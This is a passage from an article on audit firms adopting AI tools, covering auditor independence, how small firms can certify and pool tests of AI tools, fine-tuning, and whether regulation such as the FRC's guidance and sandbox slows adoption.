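A tool that reads every payment to a client's suppliers might find that the company pays more for freight than similar companies do. If the auditor then recommends a new supplier, next year's audit may have to examine the results of the auditor's own advice. The line between reporting a finding and giving advice isn't always obvious, and firms have reasons to move toward advice. Mackenzie told Zaki that clients want an audit that offers insight into how their business is performing, and Burnet hopes AI will free auditors for more productive conversations with clients. A firm may therefore need to limit who sees a tool's output and what they do with it, even when the output is accurate.

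### Large firms and small ones

Small firms often have to buy their tools, and they have fewer audits over which to spread the work of certifying a tool. Suppose a firm is willing to spend five hours on testing for each audit that will use a tool, and each test takes half an hour. With 300 such audits, it can run 3,000 tests, enough to support an error limit of 0.1% if the tool passes them all. With ten, it can run 100, which supports a limit of only 3%.

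The vendor may have tested the tool much more thoroughly, though perhaps not on the small firm's kind of work. The FRC also notes that fine-tuning a model (training it further on selected data) can undermine reliance on the developer's tests. So if a software company fine-tunes a well-known model for accountants, a small firm that buys the result shouldn't assume that the developer's tests still apply.

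Small firms have some advantages. A practice that audits mostly local builders has less variety to test for, and its partners may know the clients well enough to notice when an output looks wrong. It can also start with tools whose output is easy to check. For example, software that checks the figures in a set of accounts against the ledger needs little certification if a separate program recomputes every total.

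Several small firms could also pool their tests. Ten firms with 100 cases each would have 1,000 between them, enough for a limit of 0.3%, provided they used the same version and settings and had similar clients. They would have to remove confidential information first, and someone would need to organise the pooling. A professional body could do this, and it would probably help small firms more than another set of general principles on AI.

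### Does regulation hold useful tools back?

Mackenzie told Zaki that KPMG can't get too far ahead of regulators, and that the firm suggests to them where standards could become "clearer or more permissive". With clearer standards, a firm would know what evidence it needs before it drops an old procedure, whereas more permissive ones would let it drop the procedure on less evidence and leave investors with much of the risk.

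Waiting to adopt a better tool means missing more misstatements. Suppose 50 of a firm's 1,000 clients have a material misstatement and the usual procedure misses 20% of them, or ten. If a new tool would miss only 12%, each year of waiting means four more missed misstatements. But if the tool would actually miss 30%, adopting it means five more a year. On these figures, switching reduces the expected number of misses if the firm is more than about 56% sure that the tool is the better one. A regulator that demanded near certainty would therefore do some harm. There is still a good case for requiring much more than 56%, because a faulty tool could fail on many audits at once and firms have an incentive to be optimistic about tools that save them money.

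Regulation doesn't seem to have stopped firms from experimenting. KPMG could run its agents through an entire audit because its staff also did the audit in the usual way. The rules mainly affect the later decision to rely on the agents and cut back the conventional work. Much of the delay in making that decision may come from uncertainty about what an inspector will accept, which guidance can reduce without lowering the standard. For example, the FRC has stated that an AI procedure need not be as persuasive as the one it replaces. A cautious firm might otherwise have assumed the opposite.

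The FRC's sandbox, where firms can try new approaches with the regulator's involvement, could help with the same problem. A firm and the regulator could agree in advance which results would justify dropping a particular test, so the firm would know what it had to show and couldn't choose a convenient measure afterwards. But a regulator that has helped design a trial may find it awkward to criticise the tool later. Publishing the results, including the failures, would reduce that risk and help firms too small to run their own trials.

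Mackenzie expects market forces to help eventually, because capital markets will price the value of an audit and demand a certain level of assurance. That would require investors to know which audits are better, and at present they can rarely tell. A firm that tests its tools thoroughly before relying on them may therefore get little reward from the market.
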